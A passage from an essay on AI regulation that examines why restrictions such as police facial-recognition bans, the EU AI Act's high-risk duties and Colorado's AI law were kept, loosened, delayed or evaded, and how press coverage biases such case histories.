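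San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in May 2019, before any of these arrests became public. Boston and Portland, Oregon, followed in 2020. Reuters counted about two dozen state and local governments that restricted the technology from 2019 to 2021. Many supporters of these laws objected to mass surveillance as well as to mistakes, so more accurate software would have addressed only part of their concern.

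Two of the best-known restrictions on police use of facial recognition were loosened within two years. New Orleans banned the technology in December 2020, and in July 2022 its council voted to let police use it to investigate violent crimes. From July 2021, Virginia barred local police from using it without the legislature's approval, which a new law gave a year later.

Rising crime explains New Orleans's repeal of its facial recognition ban better than improved accuracy does. Murders in the city had risen steeply since 2019, and the mayor and police asked for the repeal as part of their response. The software had improved a lot, but mostly before the city passed the ban. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory, had found that the share of failed searches fell from 4% in 2014 to 0.2% in 2018, two years before the ban. The city did not run its own trial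 before the repeal. Politico later examined the first year of searches and found that police had run only 15. Six produced a match, and three of those matches were wrong.

Virginia is a mixed case. Police there also argued that they needed facial recognition to solve serious crimes, but the legislature allowed it only if the software passed an accuracy test. The software must find the right person at least 98% of the time in NIST's evaluation, with little difference between demographic groups, and police can't arrest someone on the basis of a match alone.

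Virginia asked for more evidence than New Orleans did, but a 98% score only describes searches for somebody who is in the database. Wrongful arrests typically happen when the real offender isn't in it and the software returns a stranger who looks similar. The result then depends on how blurred the photo is and whether detectives look for other evidence. A laboratory can't measure what detectives do, and Virginia didn't require police departments to measure it before the restriction ended.

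Some restrictions end because the law that set them expires. California's three-year ban on facial recognition in police body cameras took effect in 2020, and legislators let it lapse at the start of 2023 without anyone having to argue that the software had become reliable.

The bans in San Francisco, Boston and Portland still stand, but police don't always obey such bans. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that officers in San Francisco and in Austin, Texas, had asked other police forces to run searches that they couldn't run themselves. The newer, looser rules in New Orleans also failed. The Post reported in 2025 that a private camera network had been sending officers there live alerts about wanted people for about two years, although the city's 2022 law didn't allow police to use facial recognition in that way. The police chief paused the alerts before the story came out. Suspects usually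 can't find out that facial recognition led police to them, and both episodes became public because reporters obtained police records.

### Duties for high-risk AI

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 permits most consequential uses of AI. It requires makers of AI for hiring, credit, education, policing and similar fields to manage risks, test for accuracy, keep records and allow human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as machinery to 2 August 2028.

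The EU delayed these duties because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply weren't ready, and a rule that nobody knows how to follow may only produce paperwork. But companies got the extra time without having to show that their hiring software was reliable. The act also largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers change the design significantly, so a later start lets more systems qualify for the exemption.

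Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in May 2024, but it never took effect. The law required developers and users of these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and it required yearly assessments of the systems' effects. The governor had doubts when he signed it. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that legislators failed to agree on changes and could only delay the law's start from February to June 2026.

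The AI company xAI then challenged the law in court, and the US Justice Department took its side. On 27 April 2026 a federal judge blocked Colorado from enforcing it, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*. Less than three weeks later the governor signed a narrower replacement, which takes effect in January 2027.

The new law keeps duties to inform people and give them certain rights when software materially influences an important decision about them. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the law drops the duty to prevent discrimination and the yearly assessments. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The change to liability is less visible but may matter as much. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset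 on AI Regulation* explains that the old law could hold each party responsible for the whole loss, while the new one divides responsibility by fault and limits developers' liability to the uses they intended, marketed or agreed to by contract. Developers will therefore bear a smaller share of the loss when a customer uses their software for something riskier.

Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that technology companies had argued the original law would drive business out of Colorado. The law's opponents won on the basis of predictions, and they may have been right about the cost. Because the law never took effect, there is no record of what compliance would have cost or how many bad decisions the law would have prevented.

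Restrictions can also tighten. In September 2026 California banned employers from leaving a decision to fire someone entirely to AI. Its governor had vetoed a broader bill on AI in the workplace a year earlier. The ban closely fits the idea of keeping AI out of consequential tasks, since losing a job is serious and hard to reverse, but it covers only decisions made by AI alone. An employer might be able to comply by having a manager approve two hundred dismissals in an afternoon without reading the files. The ban's effect will depend on what regulators and courts accept as a human decision.

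### Evidence, power and profit

The four fields differ in who could show that the AI is reliable and who would lose by asking.

| Field | Who holds the evidence | Who can stop the use | Who gains from expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | The companies; regulators see crash reports, and only Waymo publishes mileage | The DMV and the Commission, within days or weeks | The companies and their passengers; everyone on the road, if the cars are safer |
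| Medicine | Makers and the doctors they employ; the FDA for devices it reviews | The FDA; in Utah, the state office running the trial | Makers; patients who struggle to see a doctor |
| Facial recognition | Police departments; NIST for laboratory accuracy only | Councils and legislatures; judges in single cases | Police, suppliers, and politicians under pressure over crime |
| High-risk decisions | Employers, lenders and their suppliers | Regulators, once the duties take effect | Firms that save on staff; some applicants, if the software is fairer than people |

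In every case, the side that gains from expansion also holds most of the evidence. A permit system handles this better than a ban because a robotaxi company that wants to grow has to present some of that evidence. A company facing a ban or a set of duties can try to change the law instead. xAI got Colorado's law blocked without having to prove anything about its software's reliability.

Whether a restriction lasts also depends on how visible the technology's failures are. When a car drags a pedestrian, it is on the news the same night. Someone rejected by a hiring program doesn't know whether the program made a mistake, and may not know that a program was used. Regulators are therefore less likely to notice when a rule on hiring programs is broken, and voters are less likely to miss the rule once it is gone. Among robotaxis, at least Waymo's record fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that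 AI must prove itself in less critical work first. Facial recognition fits the prediction badly, since New Orleans police returned to the technology for their most serious cases.

### Why case histories mislead

Reporters cover repeals, lawsuits and scandals, but they have little reason to write about a city that passes a ban in 2020 and obeys it for six years. A collection of cases drawn from the news will therefore overrepresent failures.

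Uneven press coverage can make restrictions seem to fail far more often than they do. If 10 of 100 restrictions fail, and the press covers every failure but only one in ten of the restrictions that hold, a researcher relying on press reports will find 10 failures and 9 successes. The researcher will conclude that more than half of restrictions fail, when only a tenth do.

Facial recognition gives a rough idea of how often restrictions are reversed. Reuters counted roughly two dozen governments that had restricted it, and only two of them are New Orleans and Virginia, whose reversals appear in almost every account of the subject, including this one. Even counting a few other laws that expired or that legislators narrowed, most of the restrictions from those years don't seem to have ended in a public reversal.

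Failures can also go unreported. San Francisco's police asked other forces to run searches for them, which didn't become public until reporters requested the records. Until then, the ban would have counted as a success. Restrictions look stronger than they are when evasion goes unreported and weaker when compliance does, and these errors don't necessarily cancel out. The evidence on reliability has a similar bias, because Waymo chose to publish its mileage and a company with a worse record would have less reason to.

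A better study would start from a complete list, such as every facial-recognition law that American cities and states passed from 2019 to 2021. Researchers would check each law at fixed intervals and record whether its text had changed, whether police had followed it, and what evidence came before any change. They would also have to request records from places where nothing seemed to have happened.
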